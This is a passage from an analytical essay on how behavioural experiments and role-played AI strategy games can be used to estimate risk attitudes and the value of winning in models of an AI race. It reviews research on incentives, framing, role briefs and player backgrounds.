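Without information about beliefs, researchers can't even tell from the data whether players liked or disliked sending money. Bellemare and colleagues also tried assuming that everyone's beliefs were correct. Everyone then has the same beliefs, so the estimation gives one value of θ for each value of β but can't determine both. Players' stated beliefs differed, which allowed the researchers to estimate the two parameters separately.

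Players may state whatever beliefs would justify their choice. To check this, Bellemare and colleagues asked some participants to state beliefs without making a decision. Their answers did not differ significantly from the players', but the groups were small, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. In an AI race, a question about the rival might also make players more suspicious. An experimenter could test for this by asking only half the players and comparing how the two halves play.

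An experimenter could also remove the uncertainty about the rival by telling players that it is a program that always plays Safe. If players must also commit to one option for the whole race, a player who chooses Unsafe at a 30 percent maximum risk but Safe at 50 percent has a γ between 0.04 and 0.51, leaving aside the participation fee and any enjoyment of winning. Comparing these choices with choices against a human rival would show how much beliefs about the rival affect choices, although people may compete less keenly against software.

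Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk but not the prize. Varying both would separate a liking for risk from a liking for winning. Suppose two players face a rival they know will play Safe. One has γ = −0.5 and no special interest in coming first. The other is risk-neutral but enjoys coming first as much as 20 extra units. With a prize of 100 units, both play Unsafe at a 60 percent maximum risk and switch to Safe when it reaches 66 to 68 percent, so their choices look almost identical at every level of risk.

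Suppose the prize rises to 300 units and the maximum risk stays at 60 percent. For the player who enjoys winning, Unsafe is now worth an average of 148.6 units, including the enjoyment, and Safe is worth 159. This player switches to Safe because the enjoyment is now small compared with the money at risk. The player who likes risk keeps playing Unsafe because the payoffs are in nearly the same proportion as before.

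Measuring risk attitudes in a separate task is useful only if the same attitudes guide behaviour in the game. Lottery choices in the race experiment didn't predict Unsafe play, and Bellemare and colleagues found no significant relationship between players' lottery choices and whether they sent money. A better comparison would be a lottery with the same payoffs as the race, such as a choice between 59 units for certain and a 40 percent chance of 121.6, with no rival or story. If a player takes the sure 59 units but plays Unsafe against a programmed Safe rival, risk tolerance can't fully explain the choice. The player may enjoy winning or have misunderstood the race.

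When none of this is possible, a modeller can still report bounds. If players can hold any belief about the rival, always playing Unsafe at a 60 percent maximum risk implies only that γ is below 0.64, and always playing Safe implies only that it is above −0.27. These ranges assume that players ignore the fee and care only about money.

A role-played game can also give bounds. Suppose a team goes fast in the situation from the simple decision rule, and its notes show that it estimated a 20 to 30 percent risk of a fast win going wrong. If the team cares only about average results, its D/V must be below 2.

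A bound like this can be enough for a race model. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the winner takes all and the rival races, a government pauses only if D/V is above 8.9 or 2.2, depending on how uncertain the technology is. A government with a ratio below 2 would race in both cases, so the modeller doesn't need its exact value. If the rival pauses, the thresholds fall to 1.6 and 0.8, so the modeller would need a tighter bound to predict the government's choice.

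## Payment, points and low stakes

Bounds like these assume that a team chose what it thought was best for the government or company it was playing. This assumption is safest when a game is incentive-compatible, meaning that players do best by choosing as they truly prefer. Role-played games rarely are. The outcome doesn't affect players' jobs or income, so motives that would hardly matter in a real race can decide a move. A player may attack a rival's data centre out of boredom, bargain hard to impress a boss across the table, or deploy an untested system out of curiosity. Someone who wants to teach colleagues about AI risk may show restraint or deliberately cause a memorable disaster.

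The stakes were small in the paid experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. The prize was £2, and at worst a player earned only the fixed payment for taking part. A modeller who applies those choices to a race worth billions has to assume that people treat risk the same way as the sums grow.

### Larger sums and risk aversion

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested that assumption on 212 people, most of them students. Each person made ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safe gamble four times and then switches, and a more risk-averse person switches later.

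The researchers then multiplied all the amounts by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original amounts, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. Some participants made these higher-stakes choices for real money, some made them hypothetically, and many did both.

| Size of payoffs | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not tested |
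| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

As the sums grew, people became more cautious with real money but barely more cautious with imaginary money. Of the 93 people who chose with both real and imaginary money at 20 times the base stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. Fewer than 20 people took part at each of the top two stake levels, so the averages there are uncertain.

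In the utility formula we used for the six gambles, five safe choices imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.41, and seven imply one between 0.68 and 0.97. A difference of that size matters in the race. If γ is 0.3, a player who expects their rival to play Unsafe and ignores the participation fee should play Unsafe as long as the maximum risk is below 83 percent. If γ is 0.8, the same player should do so only below 40 percent.

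Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out in a comment on the paper that participants almost always made the large real choices after the small ones, so practice or contrast could have caused some of the change. In their own data, people averaged 6.4 safe choices at ten times the original payoffs if they had done the small version first, and 6.0 if they hadn't. Holt and Laury (2005) then ran a new experiment in which 168 students each saw only one version, and still found that higher real payoffs led to more safe choices. With real money, the average rose from 5.7 safe choices at the original payoffs to 6.7 at 20 times. With hypothetical money, it went from 5.6 to 5.7.

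It is much harder to say how far it goes. In their first paper, Holt and Laury fitted a formula in which relative risk aversion, the quantity that γ measures, rises with the payoff x in dollars. With their estimates, it is

0.269 + 0.0212·x^0.731.

This gives 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.2 at $180, and it fits their data well, but at $1 million it gives more than 500. A person with those preferences would take a sure $1 million over a coin flip between $998,500 and any larger sum, however large, which is absurd. We can be fairly confident that a γ from a £2 game is too low for choices about a few hundred pounds, but we can't calculate from these experiments what γ should be for a national government.

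A single γ may also describe people less well as the stakes rise. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, ran a test with students in Nairobi, where the largest prize was worth about $400, or four to five months' income. They used a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- an amount X for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of X, a 10 percent chance of 5X and a 1 percent chance of nothing
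- an 11 percent chance of X, or a 10 percent chance of 5X

The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of X removed from both options. Under expected utility, the theory behind every γ calculated so far, a person who prefers the first option in one pair must prefer it in the other. Many people instead choose the certain option in the first pair and the riskier option in the second. Gneezy and colleagues found that departures from the theory became more common when they multiplied the stakes by 100. If people give certainty extra weight when the stakes are high, a government might value a verified pause more than any γ estimated from a small lottery would imply.

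### When unpaid answers match paid ones

Payment may matter less than economists think. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four standard risk tasks to 1,727 people, including 838 private investors and 251 professional ones. One group received only a fixed fee of €12 for investors and €3 for students. Another group also received their winnings from one randomly chosen task, up to €60 for investors and €15 for students.

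Payment made no systematic difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which covered three groups of people and four tasks. In the other two, students and professional investors were slightly more risk-averse in Holt and Laury's task when they could win money. Payment made no systematic difference in a task where people chose among six gambles, much like the choice in the race experiment, so paying for the choice in the race experiment probably had little effect on it.

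These results fit with Holt and Laury's. Their paid and unpaid students also behaved alike at small stakes, with 5.7 and 5.6 safe choices, and differed only when the sums were larger. Hackethal and colleagues didn't test large sums and make no claim about them.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, raises a different objection to dropping payment. Most comparisons of paid and unpaid players check whether their average answers match, but researchers usually want to know how people respond to a change. If paid players chose Unsafe 70 percent of the time at a low risk and 50 percent at a high one, while unpaid players chose it 60 percent of the time at both, the averages would match, but a modeller who used the unpaid game would wrongly conclude that risk has no effect. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that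 had varied both payment and another factor, and found that comparing averages and comparing responses often gave different results, sometimes with opposite signs.

For race models, players' response to risk usually matters more than their average level of caution, because a modeller needs to know how behaviour changes when a treaty or regulator alters the odds. An unpaid game could therefore measure average caution accurately and still be a poor guide to policy.

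Unpaid answers aren't always noisier than paid ones. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to split money with someone who had no say. Hypothetical answers clustered more tightly than paid ones, around an even split, although the researchers had set out to test whether real money would reduce the scatter. The same thing happened with £5 and 308 people. More people seem to give a fair-looking answer when it costs them nothing. Players in an unpaid AI game might similarly converge on whatever looks responsible to the people in the room, and a modeller could mistake their agreement for a precise measurement.

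A large bonus does not necessarily make people choose better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Some could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than a month's income. The larger bonus made them spend about 40 percent longer on the problems, but it significantly reduced errors in only one of six types of task, a short test full of tempting wrong answers. Error rates with the large bonus were still between 40 and 90 percent. Sixty-eight researchers and students had predicted much bigger improvements.

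The study is relevant to choice precision, λ, which was very low in the race experiment, but not to risk attitudes, because its problems have correct answers. If players struggled to work out how setbacks, ties and a random ending combine, a £200 prize might have made them slower without making them much more precise.

Professionals may have better reasons than money to take a game seriously. An AI executive wouldn't change a decision for £2, but might work hard to avoid looking foolish in front of other executives. Reddie and colleagues argue that the consequences in a war game matter in proportion to how invested the players are in the outcome, and that a live opponent, a way to win and a suitable venue can all make players more invested. This is a good reason to think that absorbed players try hard, but their aim is less clear. An official who wants to perform well might try to win, to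 portray a president convincingly, or to avoid decisions that would be hard to defend at work the next day.

### The pleasure of winning

Absorbed players may also enjoy winning too much. The best evidence comes from contest experiments, in which people spend money to improve their chance of a prize and lose what they spend whether or not they win.

In the simplest version, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. A player who spends e, while the others together spend E, earns on average

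v·e/(e + E) − e,

where v is the prize. Spending another unit is worthwhile until v·E/(e + E)² falls to 1. If all n players spend the same amount, this happens at

e = (n − 1)v/n².

With four players and a prize of 120, each should spend 22.5, but people usually spend far more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found significant overspending in 28, with a median excess of 72 percent. In some experiments, the average player lost money.

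Sheremeta had earlier tested whether people simply like to win. After players had played 30 rounds for a prize of 120, he asked them to bid for a prize that he told them was worth nothing, and said they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40 percent bid anyway, and those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more for the real one (a correlation of 0.31).

If winning brings a pleasure worth w, players compete for v + w, and the formula becomes e = (n − 1)(v + w)/n². If pleasure explains all of a 72 percent excess, w is 0.72 times the prize. A modeller who ignored this pleasure would estimate that winning a 120-unit prize was worth 206 units.

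Pleasure is unlikely to explain all of it. Some people may have bid for the worthless prize because an experimenter had asked them to bid, and others may have been confused. Another of Sheremeta's experiments suggests that confusion matters. Four players again competed for 120, but some groups could spend up to 60 each and others only up to 40. The average bids were 29.3 and 21.0. With those bids, the formula gives a w of about 36 for the larger budget and −8 for the smaller one, so people would have to enjoy winning with a large budget and slightly dislike it with a small one. Random mistakes explain the difference better, because a confused player with a larger budget makes larger bids.

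In a role-played AI game, the pleasure of winning is real and the catastrophe isn't. Let k be the weight that players put on the fortunes of the government they represent, and let w be their own enjoyment of a safe win. A modeller who fits the simple decision rule to their choices then recovers

kD/(kV + w)

instead of D/V. Take a team whose members believe that a disaster is five times as bad for their country as a safe win is good, so V = 1 and D = 5. If k is 0.1 and w is 0.2, the modeller gets 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. In one version of the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government facing a racing rival pauses only if the ratio is above 2.2. The team's beliefs imply a pause, and the modeller's estimate implies a race.

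With k at 1, the estimate would be about 4.2, close enough to give the right answer in that example. The strongest reason to value immersion is that a player who cares about the simulated country gives the fictional disaster some real weight, so the fun of winning distorts the estimate less.

Some of this pleasure may belong in V, because people who run AI companies or governments are often competitive and may enjoy beating a rival for its own sake. The error arises if players enjoy winning more, relative to everything else at stake, than real leaders do. That seems likely, because little else is at stake in a game, but no study has compared the two.

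### The last turn and the missing catastrophe

Players have less reason to be cautious at the end of a game, because rivals can't retaliate after the final turn, allies can't withdraw their trust, and nobody has to live in the resulting world. Players who hold back may also never learn whether their system would have worked.

Suppose a team on its last turn can deploy a system with a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, or hold back and lose the race safely. If V is 1 and D is 2, deploying is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the team's country. With k at 0.1, that shrinks to −0.02, so curiosity worth 0.03 would make the team deploy. A modeller who ignored curiosity would conclude that D/V was below 1.5. This weakens the most striking result from Intelligence Rising, that no team ever delayed deploying the final system because of imminent safety concerns, since teams often reached that system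 on the last turn.

Fernández Domingos and Han partly solved this problem by ending each race at random, so players never knew whether a round was the last. A facilitator could do the same with a die, if players' schedules allow it. To discourage teams from deploying a system out of curiosity, the facilitator could announce that every finished system will get a safety roll after the game, whether or not it was deployed. Teams would then find out what would have happened without risking a catastrophe in the game.

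Game incentives cannot make a catastrophe real. In the race experiment, a winner who suffered a setback was at most about 17 units worse off than someone who had lost an average-length race, and the prize was 100, so the ratio of extra loss to prize was at most about 0.17. Many race models require evidence about ratios of 1, 5 or more. With a £2 prize, a ratio of 5 would require a disaster to cost players £10 more than losing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that imposing financial losses on participants raises ethical problems, which is one reason researchers use hypothetical choices.

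Experimenters usually get around this by giving people money first and letting them lose it. But Sheremeta reports that people bid less in contests when they have earned the money than when the experimenter gave it to them, so players who risk a gift will probably look more reckless than they would be with their own savings. Having them earn the £10 in an earlier task would help, but losing it would still have little effect on them and would put no one's life at risk.

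### Which way the estimates lean

Most of these influences make players look more willing to race than they would be if they had something to lose. The table lists the errors a modeller is likely to make by taking players' choices at face value.

| Parameter | Unpaid role-played game | Paid game with a small prize |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | Probably too low | Probably too low |
| Value of winning (V), relative to D | Probably too high | Too high if players enjoy winning |
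| Disaster risk accepted for speed | Probably too high, but an audience could reverse this | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest for γ, at least for stakes up to a few hundred dollars. In a role-played game, players who want to seem responsible shift the estimates in the opposite direction from thrill-seekers, and they could outnumber the thrill-seekers in some groups.

The table describes only V's size relative to the cost of disaster. The error in V's absolute size could go in either direction. A player may enjoy winning a game but have no idea how much a president would give up to keep a lead over China.

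The error in D/V carries over to the safety-speed exchange rate. A player with a ratio of 5 accepts up to 0.2 points of disaster risk for each extra point of chance of a safe win. If the modeller estimates the ratio at 1.7, the same player appears to accept 0.6 points, or three times as much. In the paid race, however, the direction of the error is unclear because the experiment left out some influences toward caution and others toward speed. A player's setback never hurt anyone else, and real racers might be more careful if theirs could. The players also had no investors, voters or generals urging them to hurry, as real racers do.

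Low choice precision also distorts the results by pulling every average towards 50 percent. This makes the group look reckless when careful players would almost always choose Safe, and cautious when they would almost always choose Unsafe.

### Partial remedies

An experimenter with a small budget can offer large prizes by paying only a few players. Instead of racing for £2 each, players could race for £200, with one in 100 receiving their winnings. The average cost is the same, and under expected utility theory, players should choose as if payment were certain. Fitzgerald favours real stakes of this kind over hypothetical ones. But a one-in-100 chance of payment turns a sure £118 (59 units at £2 each) into a gamble, and Gneezy and colleagues avoided random payment for that reason. Their results suggest that people depart most from expected utility when the prizes are large, which is when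 an experimenter would most want to pay at random.

With lottery tickets, each unit a player earns buys a small chance, say 0.1 percent, of a fixed £500 prize. In the 60 percent version of the race, against a rival known to play Safe in all nine rounds, always playing Safe earns 59 units, or a 5.9 percent chance of the prize. Always playing Unsafe earns 121.6 units with a probability of 40 percent, for an overall chance of about 4.9 percent. The only final outcomes are £500 and nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility should prefer the higher chance, whatever their γ.

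That makes tickets useless for measuring risk aversion but helpful for measuring the pleasure of winning. A player who still chooses Unsafe in this situation can't be doing so because they like risk, so the reason must be enjoyment or error. A final round with a worthless prize, like Sheremeta's, would help to tell those two apart, though not perfectly.

*High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* describes a related method of inducing preferences so that an experiment with small payments reproduces choices at high stakes. This could help test whether a race model's predictions hold for very cautious players. It couldn't show how cautious real leaders are, because the experimenter has to choose the players' level of caution, just as with an assigned prize.

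Role-played games could give players something to lose by carrying results over from one session to the next. In a league, for instance, a team that causes a disaster could forfeit its place in all later games. If each later game is worth half a win on average and six remain, the team loses three expected wins. This loss shrinks as the league nears its end, unless the league's length is random. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another game, the team loses two expected wins whenever the disaster happens. The designer has again chosen D/V, so the league would show how players respond to a serious loss but not how much they fear a real one. It would also be hard to arrange with senior officials, who may struggle to find four hours for a single session.

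Public accountability is cheaper. A facilitator could tell teams at the start that they will have to justify their main decisions to the whole room, or to a panel of experts, after the game. That should discourage moves made out of boredom. Sheremeta reports that people in contests bid less when other contestants can see their photograph. Real leaders also have to answer to boards, parliaments and the press, so some of this pressure makes a game more realistic.

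But players who expect to explain themselves will choose what their audience can accept, which differs between safety researchers and defence officials. Facilitators could measure the effect by asking a random half of the teams to justify their decisions publicly and letting the others keep theirs confidential. If the public teams spent 40 percent of their research capacity on safety and the confidential teams spent 20 percent, a modeller would know that the audience accounted for a large part of the apparent exchange rate, and could report the range between the two estimates.

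## How role briefs, wording and players' backgrounds shape choices

Even without an audience, it is unclear whose preferences a team is acting on. Someone who plays the US president and deploys an untested system may be doing what they would do in office, doing what they think the real president would do, or following their role brief, the sheet or talk that tells players who they are and what they are trying to achieve. A race model needs the real leader's preferences, which the player may never have thought about.

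Suppose a player thinks a disaster would be 20 times as bad as a safe win would be good, so their D/V is 20. They believe the president's ratio is 0.5, and their brief says voters won't forgive second place. Under the simple decision rule, where the cut-off is 0.76, this player goes slow if they follow their own values and fast if they portray the president. They probably also go fast if they follow the brief, in which case the modeller learns only what the designer wrote.

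Portraying a leader may also help explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team delay deployment over safety. Some players may have deployed because they believed a real chief executive would.

Before the game, a facilitator could privately ask each player how bad they think a disaster would be compared with a win, and how bad the leader they are about to play would consider it. If teams' choices follow their views of the leader more closely than their own values, the game mainly provides opinions about leaders, and its usefulness depends on how accurate those opinions are.

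### What the brief tells players to want

In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues told players to try to bring about a world in line with their role's goals, while respecting real-world constraints. The goals came from different sources. Sometimes the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player before the session, developing the role. In other games, players did their own background reading, and a later version of the game supplied sheets about each organisation and character. A chief executive's V could therefore come from a facilitator, a news article or the player's imagination, and an analyst couldn't tell which from the moves alone.

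The online version of Intelligence Rising added formal victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everyone loses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government teams often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power because all three count towards victory. Since the rules reward this build-up, it is poor evidence of how much real governments value power. Victory conditions resemble the assigned prizes in a paid experiment, but money also lets players compare the size of a gain with the size of a loss. Under a rule such as "you win if you have the most cyber power", players have to decide for themselves how much risk of collective loss a win is worth.

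A role can also change what players believe. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which everyone read the same material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Half knew beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and half that they would represent the defendant. The two groups interpreted the material in self-serving ways, and their estimates diverged. In an older experiment by Cyert and colleagues, people made different forecasts from identical numbers depending on whether they played "cost analysts" or "sales analysts".

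The same bias could distort the risk estimates used to interpret choices in an AI game. Someone playing the head of a lab might sincerely estimate a 20 percent chance that a fast win goes wrong, but would have said 40 percent as a regulator. If this player goes fast, the first estimate implies that their D/V is below 2, and the second implies that it is below 0.25. Facilitators should therefore ask for estimates before they hand out roles and again during play. The estimates players make in the lab role could still be the better guide to real executives, who have similar reasons to think well of their own systems.

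One player's account of two AI Futures Project exercises shows how hard it is to infer anything about a role from how a game ends. In one exercise, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was worried and competent, and considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players in that game acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

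This is an anecdote from two sessions, and the briefs may not have caused the difference. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned and misaligned ones, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in one session. The account stresses bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence, while China couldn't get even an economic partner like Brazil to support its proposal. Someone else involved in the game thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. A modeller who saw only the endings might conclude that the Chinese government in the second game cared too little about safety, although its brief described the opposite.

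A designer can measure the effect of a brief by writing two versions and assigning them to players at random. Reddie and colleagues describe a game about cyber conflict in which Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used a similar design. Each player received one of four briefing packets, which differed in whether a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and whether the player could respond with a cyber operation. More than 250 people took part, including students, officials and military officers.

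In an AI game, researchers could randomly give half the US teams a brief that stresses the danger of losing control of AI, and the other half one that stresses the danger of losing to China. Everything else, including the odds and the rivals' briefs, would stay the same. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in background and worries about AI, so any difference in their choices too large to be chance can be attributed to the brief.

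Suppose 30 percent of teams with the safety brief go fast, compared with 60 percent of teams with the rivalry brief. If V is 1 and choice precision λ is 5.2, as in the earlier logit example, these shares imply a D/V of about 1.7 for the safety brief and 0.3 for the rivalry brief. Changing a few sentences in the brief would then have moved the estimate across the 0.76 cut-off. If the two shares were nearly equal, a modeller could worry much less about who wrote the brief.

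The designer could give some teams a brief that names the office but no goals, which would show what players bring to the role unprompted. The designer could also have the same people play different roles in different sessions. If someone is unusually cautious as an American president, a Chinese leader and a chief executive, the caution probably comes from the player rather than the brief.

### Names, maps and wording

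Removing real names from a game doesn't make it neutral. Players of SIGNAL saw Russia and Europe on an unlabelled map, an example of what Reddie and colleagues consider a general habit of choosing strategies with rules of thumb from the real world, or even from fiction. The International Crisis War Game uses invented countries because players tend to caricature real ones. But if "Country A" and "Country B" are racing to build a powerful AI, most players will probably think of the United States and China anyway, and the designer won't know which country each player thinks is which. Asking players after the game would help.

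A game's name can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they called the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were identical, but about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third did in the Wall Street Game. A modeller who ignored the label would estimate very different preferences for the two groups.

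Wording can also reverse people's apparent attitude to risk. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants saw the same outcomes described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

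The certain option and the gamble save the same number of people on average, so a modeller would estimate a positive γ (risk aversion) from the answers about lives saved and a negative γ from the answers about deaths. The same problem arises in an AI game, where a 30 percent chance of losing control can also be described as a 70 percent chance of keeping it. A brief about "falling behind" may also encourage players to see the status quo as a loss and gamble to avoid it, but only an experiment with both wordings could show how much this matters in a race.

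In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the story of a race for supremacy may have encouraged some players to go fast, while the word "Unsafe" may have put others off. The wording was the same at every level of risk, so it can't easily explain differences between the versions. But players might have chosen the unsafe move more or less often overall if the researchers had called the moves A and B.

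Neutral wording isn't necessarily better for calibration, because real leaders also hear about AI from advisers who use loaded words. A president who hears the phrase "falling behind China" may react as players do. The most useful experiment would compare neutral wording with the language that officials and executives use. A modeller could then report the range between the estimates from the two wordings.

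### Who plays Intelligence Rising

The players in the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied were not typical of national leaders, executives or the public. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are generally very aware of AI risk and often work on it. The other 38 were for existing groups.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
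| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so the players were clustered in social circles interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China.

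People who already worry about AI risk probably put a higher value on D than most people do. If they had played according to their own values, the games should have looked unusually cautious. But they may also distrust AI companies, and so play them as reckless. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the games, and China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States.

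These portrayals may be accurate, but they may also be stereotypes common among people who work on AI risk. If most players believe that AI companies cut corners, the companies in their games will cut corners. A modeller who calibrated a race model with those games could mistake the players' shared belief for evidence about real companies. Agreement among the 43 groups is also weaker evidence if many of their members read the same reports and go to the same conferences.

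Players also know some roles much better than others. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what the US president cares about and can do, but this was not the case for technology executives or heads of AI labs. This is a problem for race models, because the racers are often the people who run the labs.

The players, mostly American and European, were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, but the facilitators saw no clear sign that confidence made portrayals more accurate. Even American players struggled to switch quickly between presidents of different parties. Portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely. The facilitators think this reflects real uncertainty about how such a president would act, but it could also reflect differences in the players' own politics or knowledge.

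A shared assumption can change the number of racers. The Chinese government and the Chinese technology company were separate teams, but their players often spent most of the game at the same table and planned their actions together without being told to. A modeller who copied this behaviour would treat them as one racer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the number of competing firms can reverse the effect of extra resources on safety, so the choice between one racer and two could matter a great deal.

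Facilitators can't randomly assign people a career, but they can record each player's job, nationality and estimate of catastrophic risk before the game. A modeller could then check whether worried players choose differently from others in the same role. If they do, the modeller should at least avoid presenting a worried group's average as the average for governments. Otherwise, clustering is a smaller problem for the estimates.

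### Experts and ordinary players

Real leaders rarely play these games, so researchers need to know whether other people are reasonable substitutes. Reddie and colleagues point out that scholars disagree about whether studies of strategic decisions need policy elites as participants.

Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments from earlier studies. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. The groups hold different attitudes on some issues, but much of this gap comes from basic differences in their make-up rather than from the elites' expertise.

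This is encouraging for modellers who want to know how players respond to a change, such as a higher risk of disaster or a rival's offer to pause. It helps less with estimating how cautious leaders are to begin with. Students and officials might both become 10 percentage points less likely to race when the risk rises, even if the students started with a 60 percent chance of racing and the officials with a 40 percent chance.

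In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2014) had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years of relevant experience, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The leaders were more likely than students or members of the public to reject low offers. If governments behave the same way, a model based on students' choices could overestimate how readily a lagging country would accept an agreement that locked in its rival's lead.

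*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 expert players of the International Crisis War Game. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command and whether its own command was vulnerable to such a weapon.

Teams that had a cyber weapon posed a greater danger than vulnerable teams, because confidence in the weapon encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability made some of them more willing to automate the use of nuclear weapons or to delegate authority over it in advance.

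These results provide little evidence about V or D in an AI race, but the design would suit a study of one. Real cabinets may be more careful than experts in a three-hour game, but comparisons between versions of the scenario can still be informative if this affects every version about equally. The game also gives a reason to doubt that fear alone explains attacks on a front-runner in AI games. Confidence that the attack will work may matter just as much, and facilitators could test this by varying the attacker's cyber power. However, because the adversary is scripted, the game can't show how two anxious rivals would react to each other.

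Players in a role-played game also make decisions on behalf of other people, such as the citizens of a country or the shareholders of a company. In *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), a review of experiments, Polman and Wu found that people take slightly more risk when choosing for others than for themselves, by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A shift of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of taking a gamble to about 54 percent.

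An effect this small is unlikely to explain why so many teams race. Real presidents also choose for others, so the game may resemble their situation more closely in this respect than a lottery for the player's own money does. But players never meet the people who would suffer from their decisions, and nobody has measured how much more cautious meeting them would make players.

### Role-players as forecasters

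If players portray leaders, their choices amount to forecasts that researchers can compare with what the real decision-makers did. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested role-playing this way on real disputes.

Green was partly inspired by an episode in New Zealand's electricity industry. The government was splitting up its electricity generator, and executives at Contact Energy, a rival company, role-played the managers of the new companies in several trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they clashed so badly with their own expectations. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future". Contact also tried game theory but found it no help at all.

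Green's 2002 study compared role-playing with two other ways of forecasting decisions in six conflicts. Each role-player, usually a student, received one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. The players then met in groups and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time, which usually took an hour or less. They then matched their decision to one on a list. Other participants, also mostly students, read about the dispute without role-playing and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 supplied forecasts.

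The role-players chose the real decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists and 28 percent for people using unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

One of the six conflicts concerned the board of a drug company and didn't involve negotiation with the other side. The game theorists were correct 84 percent of the time, the role-players 76 percent and unaided judges only 34 percent. Green describes the board's behaviour as self-interested, and people playing board members usually made the same decision. Taking on a role can apparently lead people to choices they wouldn't predict from reading about it.

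In a follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green left out the drug company and added three conflicts. The combined results for eight conflicts are below. "Chance" is the accuracy of a random pick.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against the government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
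| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

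The role-players did best in every conflict. Their most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice did so in three. Before hearing the results, 77 people interested in conflicts had guessed how accurate each group would be, and their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

The dispute between Iraq and Syria is the closest to an AI race, since two governments were moving towards war and a third was trying to mediate. It is also the one in which the game theorists did best. This suggests that accuracy could vary widely between types of conflict in ways the averages don't show, but one case is not enough to establish that disputes between states are easier to forecast.

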